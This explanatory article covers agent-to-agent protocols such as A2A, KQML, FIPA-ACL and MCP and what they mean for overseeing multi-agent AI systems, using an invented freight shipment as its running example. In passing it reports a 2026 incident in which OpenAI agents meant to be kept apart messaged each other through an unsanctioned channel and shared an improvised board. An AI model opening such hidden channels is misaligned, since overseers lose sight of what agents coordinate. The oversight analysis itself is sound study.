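# Agent-to-agent communication protocols and the oversight of multi-agent AI systems

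## Agents, protocols and oversight: the basic ideas

Agent-to-agent communication protocols are agreed rules that let AI agents find one another, pass on work and return results, even when different companies built them. The best known, Agent2Agent (A2A), came out in April 2025. A year later more than 150 organisations supported it, according to *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* (2026), an announcement from the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the project. Oversight of multi-agent systems concerns how the people responsible for the agents can see what passes between them, understand it and step in. A protocol affects oversight because it determines much of what a record of an exchange will contain, but it does not govern exchanges that take place outside it.

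### One shipment, three companies

An *agent* is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards completing a task. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop for agents that run on large language models, in which the model receives a goal as text, writes a plan, acts through a tool, reads the result, and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question about freight prices from memory becomes an agent when it has access to a booking system and keeps working until it has found a lorry.

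In an invented example, a manufacturer must get forty crates of pump parts from Rotterdam to Zurich by Friday. Its planning agent sends the routing task to a logistics agent that a second company built and runs. The logistics agent picks a haulier and a route. Because Switzerland is outside the EU's customs union, the logistics agent also passes the customs declaration to a third company's agent. The Linux Foundation lists supply chains among the industries where organisations already run A2A in production, along with financial services, insurance and IT operations.

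These agents form a *multi-agent system*: several agents whose actions affect one another, under one operator or several. Sander and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the agents work towards a common goal. That definition fits the shipment badly because each agent acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works, and the principals here want somewhat different things. The manufacturer wants its crates in Zurich cheaply, and the logistics company wants that too, up to a point, but it may also have a contract with one haulier that it would like to fill. The tasks pass from the planning agent to the logistics agent to the customs agent in a *delegation chain*, and the manufacturer chose only the first agent in it.

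A *protocol* specifies the form, order and meaning of messages. For instance, it might require every request to carry an identifier and every reply to repeat it, so that the planning agent can tell which of its nine open requests a price belongs to. A *channel* is what carries the information, such as a web connection between two servers or a folder that both agents can open. Agents can follow the same protocol over many channels, or use a channel without a protocol.

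A *transcript* is the record of one agent's run: its inputs, actions, outputs and, if the operator keeps it, its reasoning. Because each transcript covers a single run, the shipment produces at least three, held by three companies. The reasoning is called the *chain of thought*, which is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. The logistics agent might write "the cheaper haulier can't reach Zurich before Saturday, check rail" and then query a rail timetable. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that reads agents' activity to find unwanted behaviour. For example, a second model could read the logistics agent's chain of thought and raise an alarm if the agent plans to understate the weight of the crates.

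### Who runs the agents

The difficulty of overseeing agents depends a good deal on who runs them and for whom. In the simplest setting, one company runs many copies of one model for one principal. The copies share their training, and the company can in principle collect every transcript.

A company may also run a mixture of agents. The manufacturer's planning agent might use one vendor's model and its purchasing agent another's, and its engineers might have built them with different toolkits. Sander and colleagues name AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph among the common ones. The manufacturer is still the only principal and has the authority to demand records from every agent. However, the models differ in training and the records may differ in format, so somebody has to fit the records together.

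The shipment belongs to a third setting, in which agents of several companies serve different principals. Nobody holds all the transcripts here, partly by design. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, explains that the agent doing the work may reason over private information or call several internal tools. The agent requesting the work doesn't need access to any of this, only "a stable contract for assigning work and following the result." An *opaque agent* is one whose model, memory, tools and reasoning are hidden from the agents it works with. Companies have ordinary reasons to want opacity. The online textbook chapter *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* gives the example of a logistics agent that asks a customer-history agent whether a customer qualifies for faster shipping. Neither company should have to expose its prompts or private tools for a question with such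 a short answer.

Evidence about agents in one setting may not apply in another. The best-documented case of agents communicating in ways that nobody planned occurred within a single company, OpenAI, in 2026, and the company could read its own logs. Anything investigators found hard there would probably be harder across several companies. But some of the behaviour may have depended on the agents' shared training, and might not appear between agents trained separately.

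### Why companies want a shared protocol

Suppose that *n* vendors each want their agents to work with everyone else's, and that no common standard exists. Each vendor must connect to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying gives *n*(*n* − 1), but this counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of separate integrations is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Connecting 20 vendors in pairs takes 190 integrations. *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* points out that each one needs its own interface, login procedure and message format. With a shared protocol, each vendor writes a single adapter between its own system and the standard, for a total of 20. A 21st vendor would have to build 20 integrations without the standard, but only one adapter with it.

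The 190 is a maximum, since many vendors have no business with one another. The saving also depends on the number of vendors. Three vendors need either three integrations or three adapters, and the shipment needs only two integrations because the planning agent never talks to the customs agent. The argument for a standard therefore depends on a market in which agents regularly meet partners that their builders did not anticipate. Even then, an adapter only puts a message in a form that the other side can parse. It does not ensure that both sides take "by Friday" to mean the same hour.

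The same formula counts the pairs of agents that might talk to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by an outside group that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents came to share one improvised message board. That many agents make 719,400 possible pairs. Most of those pairs presumably never exchanged a word directly, because a shared board, like a shared protocol, lets each agent reach all the others through a single connection. Making agents easier to connect also makes the number of possible conversations grow much faster than the number of agents, which is unwelcome for an overseer.

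### An old problem and its return

Researchers wanted a common language for software agents long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, a programme funded partly by ARPA, the US defence research agency, produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). *An Overview of KQML* (Finin, McKay and Fritzson, 1992) already mentioned transport planning as a possible use. KQML drew its central idea from the philosophy of language, where a *speech act* is an utterance that does something, such as promising or ordering. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994) explain in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* that every message opens with a "performative", a word like *ask-one*, *tell* or *advertise* that marks the kind of act. In their example, an agent asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share, using a message that names the receiver, the language of the question and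 the vocabulary it assumes. In one experiment, they used KQML to link a planning agent with a scheduler for military transport, a task fairly similar to the shipment to Zurich. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began in Switzerland in 1996, developed the idea further in its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL. FIPA (2002) defined acts such as *inform*, *request* and *propose* by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. In one of its examples, an agent requests the delivery of a box to a location, and another agrees, at low priority. FIPA had 56 members in 2002, but the commercial support its founders expected never came, and the Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005.

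Language models brought the problem back in a different form. Two agents built on them can exchange plain English, which may be enough when both run on one developer's laptop. But English alone gives an agent no way to find a partner, prove whom it works for, or learn that a job has failed. Developers addressed these problems separately, and *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) concluded that the resulting patchwork made communication between agents hard to integrate, secure and scale. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) says the company launched A2A because of the need for a "common language" across frameworks. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Sander and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that no universally accepted standard had emerged. All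 the agent-to-agent protocols in their sample carry free text as well as structured data. The main change from the 1990s is that this text comes without a declared vocabulary, whereas a KQML message could specify the one its content used.

### Channels that the operator provided, and others

A *sanctioned channel* is a means of communication that the operator provided for agents to use with one another. An *unsanctioned channel* is any other means by which agents exchange information. The A2A connection between the planning agent and the logistics agent is sanctioned. If two agents that the manufacturer runs separately can both save files to the same storage service, and they begin to leave each other notes in the file names, that channel is unsanctioned, even if the notes contain only delivery times.

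The distinction therefore depends on what the operator set up, not on what the messages contain. Agents can send stolen passwords over a sanctioned channel, or harmless messages over an unsanctioned one. OpenAI draws much the same line in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of a security breach by its own models: "Agent communication is not problematic behavior on its own." The company gives some of its agents a tool for working together on a task. In the incident, agents that it meant to keep apart wrote messages to each other in a service for installing software.

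The distinction is slightly less clear between companies. If the logistics company sets up a private connection to the customs vendor, it has sanctioned that channel, but the manufacturer may not know the channel exists, even though it has a stake in what passes through.

### What an overseer must be able to do

*Oversight* is the ability of responsible people to see what agents do, understand it, and correct or stop it. With several agents, oversight also requires attributing an outcome to the agent that caused it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, argues that methods designed for single agents may not carry over, because collusion and cascading failures are properties of a population of agents. It asks for methods that still work when the agents have several principals and the overseer observes only part of what happens.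 A funding call states what its writers think is missing, so it is weak evidence that existing methods fail. The shipment example shows fairly concretely where those methods would have difficulty.

Oversight starts with seeing what agents communicate, and an overseer may see only part of it. The manufacturer can read its own agent's transcript, which holds the request and the reply. Unless the logistics agent mentions the customs vendor, the manufacturer will not learn that a third company handled its data. Even an intermediary that passes messages between agents may not see their content. In the KQML system of Finin and colleagues, a separate program called the router handled every message to and from an agent without reading the content. A log from such a router would record the sender, the receiver and the type of act, but not the content.

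Understanding is harder, because a readable message can still mislead. FIPA tried to pin meaning down in logic. Under its definition, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a proposition φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

In words, *i* believes φ and does not believe that *j* already holds a view, firm or tentative, on whether φ is true. The purpose of the act is for *j* to come to believe φ as well. This definition is exact, but an overseer can learn almost nothing about a particular agent from it, because it assumes that the sender is sincere. FIPA treated insincere agents as out of scope. It also acknowledged that it had not solved conformance testing, which means showing that a program behaves as the definitions require. An overseer who reads "inform: the crates weigh 900 kilograms" knows what the sender should believe, but would need other evidence of what it does believe.

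Suppose next that the crates are stuck at the border because the declaration gave the wrong weight. The planning agent may have supplied a bad figure, the logistics agent may have wrongly converted it from pounds, or the customs agent may have misread a correct message. To attribute the error, someone has to trace the weight through three companies' records, which requires at least an identifier that all three kept. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants tools that trace failures back to particular agents, interactions or delegation chains.

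Finally, the overseer must be able to stop the work, which may depend on agents it can ask but not control. FIPA-ACL has an act called *cancel*, which tells another agent that the sender no longer intends an action to happen. FIPA states that this does not oblige the other agent to stop. A sender that wants the work to end should send a request to stop, which the other agent is free to ignore. The manufacturer can switch off its own planning agent at any moment, but the lorry that the logistics agent has already booked will still set off unless the logistics company, or its agent, agrees to call it back.

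## How one agent hands work to another under Agent2Agent

In A2A, the *client agent* asks for work and the *remote agent* does it. In the shipment to Zurich, the manufacturer's planning agent is the client and the logistics company's agent is the remote agent. When the logistics agent delegates work to the customs vendor, it becomes a client itself, and the same steps repeat one link further down the delegation chain.

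*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developers' guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, lists four objects in the protocol. An *Agent Card* is a file that describes an agent and how to reach it. A *message* carries text, files or data from one side to the other. A *task* is a unit of work with its own identifier and a defined set of states. An *artifact* is whatever the task produces, such as a booking confirmation. Most of the rest of version 1.0 covers how these objects are sent between computers.

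### Why A2A agents stay opaque

The planning agent cannot see how the logistics agent works. It sees only the logistics agent's card, a task identifier, the states the task passes through and, if the task succeeds, a result. The A2A Protocol's official *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the goal that agents should be able to exchange information securely without access to each other's internals.

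The A2A Protocol project's README gives two reasons for this: security and the protection of intellectual property. Both apply to the logistics company. Its agent's memory may hold each haulier's rates and the terms of other customers' contracts, and its prompt may contain its rule for favouring one haulier over another.

Opacity also keeps the protocol independent of any one toolkit. LangGraph and CrewAI agents keep their plans and memories in different forms. A protocol for sharing memory would have to define what a memory is and revise that definition whenever a toolkit changed. A2A avoids this problem by letting agents from both toolkits delegate work to each other, in the Linux Foundation's words, "without sharing internal memory." It also leaves out the sender's beliefs, on which FIPA had based its definitions.

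The project's own command-line tool shows how little a client learns about the agent it contacts. A2A Protocol's *Meet the A2A CLI* (2026) introduces the tool, which lets a person or a script contact an A2A agent from a terminal. It can also put any program that reads and prints text behind an A2A address. The demonstration uses a few lines of Python that number the words in a message, with a short delay in place of real work. The client gets an ordinary reply, and nothing in the exchange reveals that no AI model took part. The project intends this option for learning and testing, not production, but a client in production could not tell whether a model was involved either.

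The specification describes agents as "potentially opaque", so the logistics company may tell its customer as much as it likes. However, A2A has no standard field for an agent's reasoning, so a manufacturer that wants to read it must negotiate for it separately. Until then, the manufacturer's auditors know no more than its own agent does.

### Finding the logistics agent

The planning agent starts with the logistics company's domain name. It sends an ordinary web request for the file at the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on that domain, and the server returns the card. The path follows RFC 8615, the internet standard for files that programs expect at a fixed place. The card is written in JSON, a text format of named values. Shortened, and with the *https* prefix left off the web addresses, the logistics agent's card might look like this:

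```json
{
  "name": "Freight Router",
  "description": "Plans and books road and rail freight in Europe",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": {"organization": "Example Logistics"},
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
     "url": "grpc.logistics.example:443"},
    {"protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
     "url": "logistics.example/a2a"}
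  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": {"location": "header", "name": "X-Partner-Key"}
    }
  },
  "skills": [
    {"id": "route-freight", "name": "Route freight",
     "description": "Finds and books a route for crated goods",
     "tags": ["freight", "road", "rail"],
     "examples": ["Move 12 crates from Lyon to Turin by Monday"]}
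  ]
}
```

The `supportedInterfaces` list gives the addresses at which the agent accepts requests, in order of preference. Each entry names a *binding*, the technical form in which calls are sent. Version 1.0 has three: gRPC, which uses a compact binary format; JSON-RPC, which wraps a named function call in JSON; and plain web requests with JSON. The client uses the first entry it can. If the planning agent cannot use gRPC, it takes the second address and still has the same functions available, because the specification requires all three bindings to offer them. If the client cannot use any entry, no exchange takes place.

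A client's model reads the `skills` field to decide whether this agent suits the job. Ghumare compares the example requests in this field to product copy, which seems fair, since the company selling the service writes them. Google Cloud's reference defines a skill as a set of actions that the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", but the protocol does not test this. The `capabilities` field is stricter. If an agent does not list push notifications there, it must return a specific error whenever a client tries to set them up.

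Discovery can fail simply because the client doesn't know the agent's domain. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* describes curated registries as an alternative, in which an organisation keeps a catalogue of agents that clients can search. A developer can also enter a card by hand. But the specification defines no standard registry interface, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, so a client built to search one catalogue may be unable to search another. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation added consolidating registry work to the project's roadmap.

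Even at a known domain, the card may be missing or malformed. APIs.io, a directory of programming interfaces, grades published cards. Its *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers with a card at the standard path, and 258 of those cards conform to version 1.0.0. A strict client might reject the other 163, nearly two in five. Other companies publish a card elsewhere. Vectara, which sells AI agents, gives the path of its version 1 card as `/.well-known/a2a/v1/agent-card.json` in its documentation, *A2A Protocol*, so a client that tries only the standard path would miss it.

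Companies must also decide how much to publish. Anyone, including competitors, can read a public card, so the project advises requiring a login for any card that contains sensitive details. But a card that requires a login is no use to a client that has never dealt with the company. The protocol therefore lets a company publish a short public card and keep a fuller one, which the operation `GetExtendedAgentCard` returns to clients that have logged in. The logistics company might list its contract-only services only in the fuller card.

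Someone who broke into the company's web server could replace the address in the card and receive the manufacturer's orders. Version 1.0 therefore supports signed cards. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, a page of the project's documentation, signed cards combine JSON Web Signatures with a standard for writing JSON in canonical form, which makes equivalent versions of a card identical byte for byte. The company leaves out the signature field, puts the rest of the card in canonical form, and signs the result with a private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the company's public key. The canonical form keeps a genuine signature valid even if a server reorders the card's fields.

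Signing the card is optional. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved the card, but not that the agent can find a train to Zurich. It also helps only if the client has a reason to trust the key. If the planning agent fetched the key from the server the intruder controls, the intruder could have replaced both the card and the key.

### Logging in and agreeing on a version

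The card specifies how the client logs in. Rijo lists the five schemes A2A supports: an API key, which is a fixed secret string; the standard login methods of the web protocol HTTP; OAuth 2.0, which issues temporary tokens with limited rights; OpenID Connect, which adds proof of identity to OAuth; and mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates. The card above requires a key in a request header called `X-Partner-Key`.

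A2A does not govern how the manufacturer gets that key. Someone at the logistics company probably issues it after the two firms sign a contract. So the planning agent can read the card of an agent it has never contacted and still be unable to send it a job. Since version 0.2.1 of May 2025, the A2A specification has required servers to authenticate every request, but it lets each company decide what an authenticated client may do. A developer can also leave out authentication by accident. The JavaScript example in Ghumare's guide runs with authentication switched off, which suits a demonstration on one machine, but a developer who copied it unchanged into a real booking service would leave that service open to anyone.

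The login also does not identify the person making the request. Rachel Neriya Schifter reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) that the protocol did not carry this information when Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents of its AI assistant behind A2A. Suppose one of the manufacturer's clerks may spend 500 euros on freight and another 5,000. The logistics agent receives the same partner key in both cases, so either the manufacturer enforces the limits before the request leaves, or the two companies agree on an extra field for the clerk's identity. Schifter says Eon would still choose A2A again.

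Both sides also need to use the same version. The client sends a header, `A2A-Version: 1.0`, with every request. If the header is absent, the server must assume version 0.3, not the latest one. A server that doesn't support the requested version answers with `VersionNotSupportedError`. This matters because 1.0 changed the messages themselves. The second part of Ghumare's guide, also in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* series, lists the changes, two of which are visible in a single line:

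```
0.3   {"kind": "text", "text": "Deliver by Friday"}   state: "working"
1.0   {"text": "Deliver by Friday"}                   state: "TASK_STATE_WORKING"
```

A program written for 0.3 may discard a message that lacks the `kind` field. The server can prevent this by listing a second interface with `protocolVersion` set to 0.3 and serving older clients there. Mixed versions were common in 2026 because software moved to 1.0 slowly. The project's own JavaScript toolkit reached general availability for 1.0 in July, four months after the specification. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) date the switch in the company's integration software to 3 August and describe it as a breaking change.

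### Sending the request

The planning agent can now call `SendMessage`:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-91",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Move 40 crates of pump parts from Rotterdam to Zurich by Friday."},
      {"data": {"crates": 40, "totalWeightKg": 900}},
      {"url": "files.pumps.example/packing-list.pdf",
       "mediaType": "application/pdf"}
    ]
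  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

A message has a role and one or more parts. The role is `ROLE_USER` if the client sent the message and `ROLE_AGENT` if the remote agent did. A `ROLE_USER` message need not come from a human. The planning agent uses that role even if nobody at the manufacturer has looked at the request. Each part holds one kind of content. The example has text, structured data and a link to a file. A fourth kind, `raw`, puts a file's bytes in the message itself, so the recipient doesn't need access to the manufacturer's file server.

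The specification defines the message structure but leaves the contents of a `data` part to the two companies. The manufacturer chose the field name `totalWeightKg`. If the logistics agent expects a field called `weight`, in pounds, the message is still valid A2A. A language model can probably work out what the sender meant, which is a large part of why this looseness is tolerable, but the protocol doesn't check that it has done so correctly.

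A lost connection can lead to duplicated work. If the network fails and no reply arrives, the planning agent cannot tell whether the logistics agent received its request. If it sends the request again, it may end up with two lorries. The specification allows the remote agent to recognise the repeat by its `messageId` but does not require it to, so a careful client would find out beforehand how the remote agent handles duplicates.

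By default, `SendMessage` also keeps the client waiting until the task finishes or pauses. According to Ghumare, this surprises almost everyone building their first client. The default is reasonable for a five-second answer, but during a twenty-minute job, some server along the way will probably close the connection before the answer arrives. The `returnImmediately` setting in the example avoids the wait.

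A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* describes two ways the remote agent may reply. For a short question, such as whether the company delivers to Zurich, it can return a plain message, which ends the exchange. For longer work, it creates a task. The remote agent chooses which to use, so the client must be ready for both. A plain message creates no task for the client to look up, follow or cancel later.

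### The life of a task

For the shipment, the logistics agent opens a task:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-408",
    "contextId": "ctx-zurich",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED"}
  }
}
```

The `id` refers to this piece of work. The `contextId` groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. If the remote agent runs on a language model, it can use the `contextId` to decide which earlier messages to put back in front of the model, as the A2A Protocol project suggested in 2025. A task usually takes this path, here without the prefix `TASK_STATE_`:

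```
                  +--> INPUT_REQUIRED --+
                  |                     |
SUBMITTED --> WORKING <-----------------+
                  |                     |
                  +--> AUTH_REQUIRED ---+
                  |
                  +--> COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED or REJECTED
```

| State | Kind | Meaning | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | active | The agent has acknowledged the task | Wait, follow it or ask to cancel |
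| WORKING | active | The agent is working on it | Wait, follow it or ask to cancel |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | interrupted | The agent needs more information | Answer, or ask to cancel |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | interrupted | The agent needs a login or permission | Arrange it, or ask to cancel |
| COMPLETED | terminal | The task finished successfully | Collect the result |
| FAILED | terminal | The task ended with an error | Start a new task |
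| CANCELED | terminal | The task stopped before completion | Start a new task |
| REJECTED | terminal | The agent decided not to do the task | Start a new task or go elsewhere |

The specification has a ninth state, UNSPECIFIED, only because the underlying data format needs a value for zero. An agent can reject a task at once or after doing some work. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, allows this whenever the agent has determined that it "can't or won't proceed."

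The two interrupted states give people and client agents a chance to step in. Suppose the logistics agent finds that the cheaper haulier would arrive on Saturday. It can pause the task and ask:

```json
{
  "id": "task-408",
  "contextId": "ctx-zurich",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-a3",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [{"text": "Road arrives Saturday. Rail arrives Friday and costs 310 euros more. Which do you want?"}]
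    }
  }
}
```

The client answers with another `SendMessage` that contains the same task identifier, and the task can go back to WORKING. At the manufacturer, the planning agent might pass the question to a shipping clerk, or it might decide on its own that 310 euros is fine. The answer has the role `ROLE_USER` in both cases, so the logistics agent cannot tell from it whether a person approved the extra cost. A company that wants human approval above a certain price has to build that rule into its own client. The company also depends on the remote agent to ask. The logistics agent could have booked the train without asking, and its task would have gone straight from WORKING to COMPLETED.

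AUTH_REQUIRED works similarly, except that the agent needs access rather than an answer. The customs agent might find that it can file the declaration only through the manufacturer's own account with the customs authority, so it moves its task to AUTH_REQUIRED. The logistics agent does not have that access either, so it can put its own task into the same state, and the request travels up the chain until it reaches someone at the manufacturer who can grant it. It is safer for that person to log in with the customs authority directly. If the planning agent put the password into a message instead, the logistics company would have it too, probably in its stored task history. The agent that paused a task decides how long it waits, and the train may fill up before anyone grants access.

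A task that has reached a terminal state cannot be restarted. If the planning agent sends it another message, the server must return `UnsupportedOperationError`. To move the delivery from the morning to the afternoon after the booking is complete, the manufacturer's agent therefore has to open a new task. It can reuse the original task's `contextId` to link the two.

The remote agent marks a task COMPLETED when it judges the work to be done. A2A has no state in which the client confirms that the work is acceptable. If the logistics agent books a train to the wrong terminal and considers the job done, the task becomes COMPLETED and its state does not change afterwards.

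### Following the work while it runs

A route search can take a while, and the client has three ways to follow it.

With *polling*, the client calls `GetTask` at intervals to read the task's current state. This works even from inside a company network that accepts no incoming connections, but many of the requests return nothing new. Ghumare's guide models a task with four events. If such a task lasts twenty minutes and the client polls every ten seconds, it makes 120 requests to learn of four changes. The client can still miss a change if the task pauses for a login and resumes between two polls, because both polls show WORKING.

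With *streaming*, the client keeps one connection open and the server sends each change as it happens. If the connection breaks, the client calls `SubscribeToTask` to resume the stream, but the call fails if the task has ended in the meantime. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's official definitions, lists this error as `UnsupportedOperationError`, and the client must then fetch the outcome with `GetTask`. Vectara's service for older clients instead sends the finished task once and closes the stream, so developers used to that behavior may not expect the error under 1.0.

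A *webhook* reverses the direction. The client leaves an address with the remote agent, which sends a short notice there whenever the task changes:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-408",
    "contextId": "ctx-zurich",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"}
  }
}
```

This suits jobs that last for hours, since neither side has to hold a connection open. It is also the riskiest of the three, because the logistics company's server sends requests to an address chosen by an outsider. A malicious client could enter an address inside the company's own network and use the agent to reach machines that are closed to the internet. To prevent this, according to Ghumare, the specification says agents should refuse to call private network addresses. Agents must also include the credentials that the client supplied, so that the client can recognise a genuine notice. They should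 give up on a call after 10 to 30 seconds and try again at growing intervals. The client must check that it created the task named in the notice. It should also expect the same notice more than once, since a planning agent that ordered a crane at each "completed" message could order two.

Streaming and webhooks are optional, and an agent that supports them must declare them in its card. Before version 1.0, a client that lost its task identifiers, for example in a crash, also lost access to its tasks. Version 1.0 added `ListTasks`, which returns the client's tasks and can filter them by state or conversation. After a restart, the planning agent can use it to request every task in `ctx-zurich` that is still running.

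### Results, cancellation and errors

The output of a task arrives as one or more artifacts, which consist of the same kinds of parts as messages. The booking could come back as a document for people and data for programs:

```json
{
  "artifactId": "booking-1",
  "name": "Rail booking Rotterdam-Zurich",
  "parts": [
    {"url": "logistics.example/bookings/408.pdf",
     "mediaType": "application/pdf"},
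    {"data": {"mode": "rail", "arrival": "Friday 14:00", "priceEur": 1240}}
  ]
}
```

A program can read the artifact without parsing a conversation, but the protocol doesn't check that the artifact's parts agree. If the PDF gave the arrival time as 16:00 and the data gave it as 14:00, the artifact would still be valid.

A client calls `CancelTask` to ask the remote agent to stop a task. The agent tries to comply, but as with FIPA's *cancel*, the client cannot force it to stop. If the task has already ended, the agent returns `TaskNotCancelableError`. If the task is still running, the agent may be unable to stop it at that stage, or its developer may never have written the code to do so. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum about testing old and new versions together, uses a sample agent whose cancel function only raises the exception "cancel not supported". This is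 harmless in a sample, but many real agents are built from samples.

Cancellation also covers only one task in the chain. If the logistics agent stops `task-408`, the declaration it ordered from the customs agent is a separate task, with its own identifier on another company's server, and the logistics agent has to cancel it separately. The manufacturer cannot do so because it has neither the identifier nor a login with the customs vendor. The CANCELED status means only that the task has stopped, and the contract determines whether the haulier refunds the money.

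A task is marked FAILED when the agent took the job on but could not finish it, for instance because every train was full. An error means that a call was invalid. The specification names these errors so that a program can respond to each one differently. After `VersionNotSupportedError` it should try another interface, and after `PushNotificationNotSupportedError` it should poll for updates. Some errors report mistakes by the remote agent. Within one stream, that agent must either send a single message and stop, or open a task and send updates until the stream ends. If it sends an update before opening the task, or a plain message afterwards, it triggers `InvalidAgentResponseError`. Version 0.3 servers tolerated such mixtures, and Ghumare describes this as the most common cause of breakage in a migration. The error appears only when the agent runs, so a developer who tests only quick replies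 may first see it when a customer is using the agent.

### Versions and governance

A2A began inside Google. Rijo dates the first entry in the project's code repository to 25 March 2025 and the public announcement, made with more than 50 partner companies at Google's Cloud Next conference, to 9 April. The announcement set out five principles, including building on existing standards and supporting long-running tasks. The finished design follows both, using ordinary web requests and logins, and providing pauses and webhooks for work that outlasts a connection. The first numbered release, 0.1.0, followed on 19 May.

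Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. The founding organisations were Google, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. On 30 July, version 0.3 renamed the card file from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json`. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August. Version 1.0, released on 12 March 2026, introduced the ordered list of interfaces, the `ListTasks` operation and the new message format. Ghumare, who wrote about the protocol in 2025, concedes that almost everything in that year's guides, including his own, is now wrong in its details.

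On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where it joined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) justifies the move on the grounds that neutral governance should protect the standard from a single vendor's constraints and let the community shape its roadmap. The Linux Foundation also directs the Agentic AI Foundation, so the change was smaller than it sounds. By November 2026, the newest stable release was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate, in the last round of testing before publication.

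None of these bodies handles the messages between agents. The foundation maintains the standard's text and the shared code. The planning agent's request goes directly from the manufacturer's servers to the logistics company's, so there is no central operator that could produce a copy of the exchange or halt it. Unless the companies add an intermediary, the only records are those the two sides keep.

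## Other protocols and what each leaves open

The logistics company could sell its agent's services without A2A. It could offer the agent as a tool, give it an identity that customers can check without a central registry, or let it work out a message format with each customer. Different protocols support each of these options. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several more, and three of the protocols she names share the abbreviation ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the situation to her as a "land grab". Branscombe adds that there is a commercial reason for it, because a company that controls how agents find services also influences which services they find.

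### An agent behind a tool call

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside data and software. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The host is the AI application, the client inside it sends requests, and the server offers tools and data. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The client calls `tools/list` to see the tools and `tools/call` to run one.

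The server's operator decides what the server does when a client calls a tool. A tool named `route_freight` might look up a price in a database or start an agent that spends twenty minutes comparing hauliers, and the client sends the same request in both cases.

According to the Linux Foundation, MCP connects an agent to internal tools and data, while A2A connects agents across organisations. The division is less clear in practice. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, publishes reference agents for buying and selling advertisements. According to Rijo, these agents use MCP as their primary route and A2A for conversational queries. Sander and colleagues expect short-term pressure towards protocols that cover both agents and tools.

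With a tool call, the logistics company's schema can require a field called `weight_kg`, which removes the doubt an A2A message would leave about whether the weight is in kilograms or pounds. But the planning agent can't mention that the Zurich warehouse closes at four unless the schema has a field for it. The manufacturer may also fail to notice that it has delegated anything. If its security team reviews messages to other agents but not tool calls, another company's agent could book its freight every week without appearing in the review.

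### The MCP revision of July 2026

Under the previous version of MCP, from November 2025, a client opened with an `initialize` request, and the server could start a session and return an identifier for the client to include in later requests. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this suited one application talking to a program on the same computer. It caused trouble once companies ran many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among the copies, because a copy that had not started a session could not continue it unless all the copies shared a session store.

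The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the opening exchange and the protocol's sessions. Each request now contains everything a server needs to process it. A call to the logistics company's tool might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: route_freight
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "route_freight",
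   "arguments": {"from": "Rotterdam", "to": "Zurich",
                 "crates": 40, "weight_kg": 900},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "pump-planner", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":
       {"extensions": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {}}}}}}
```

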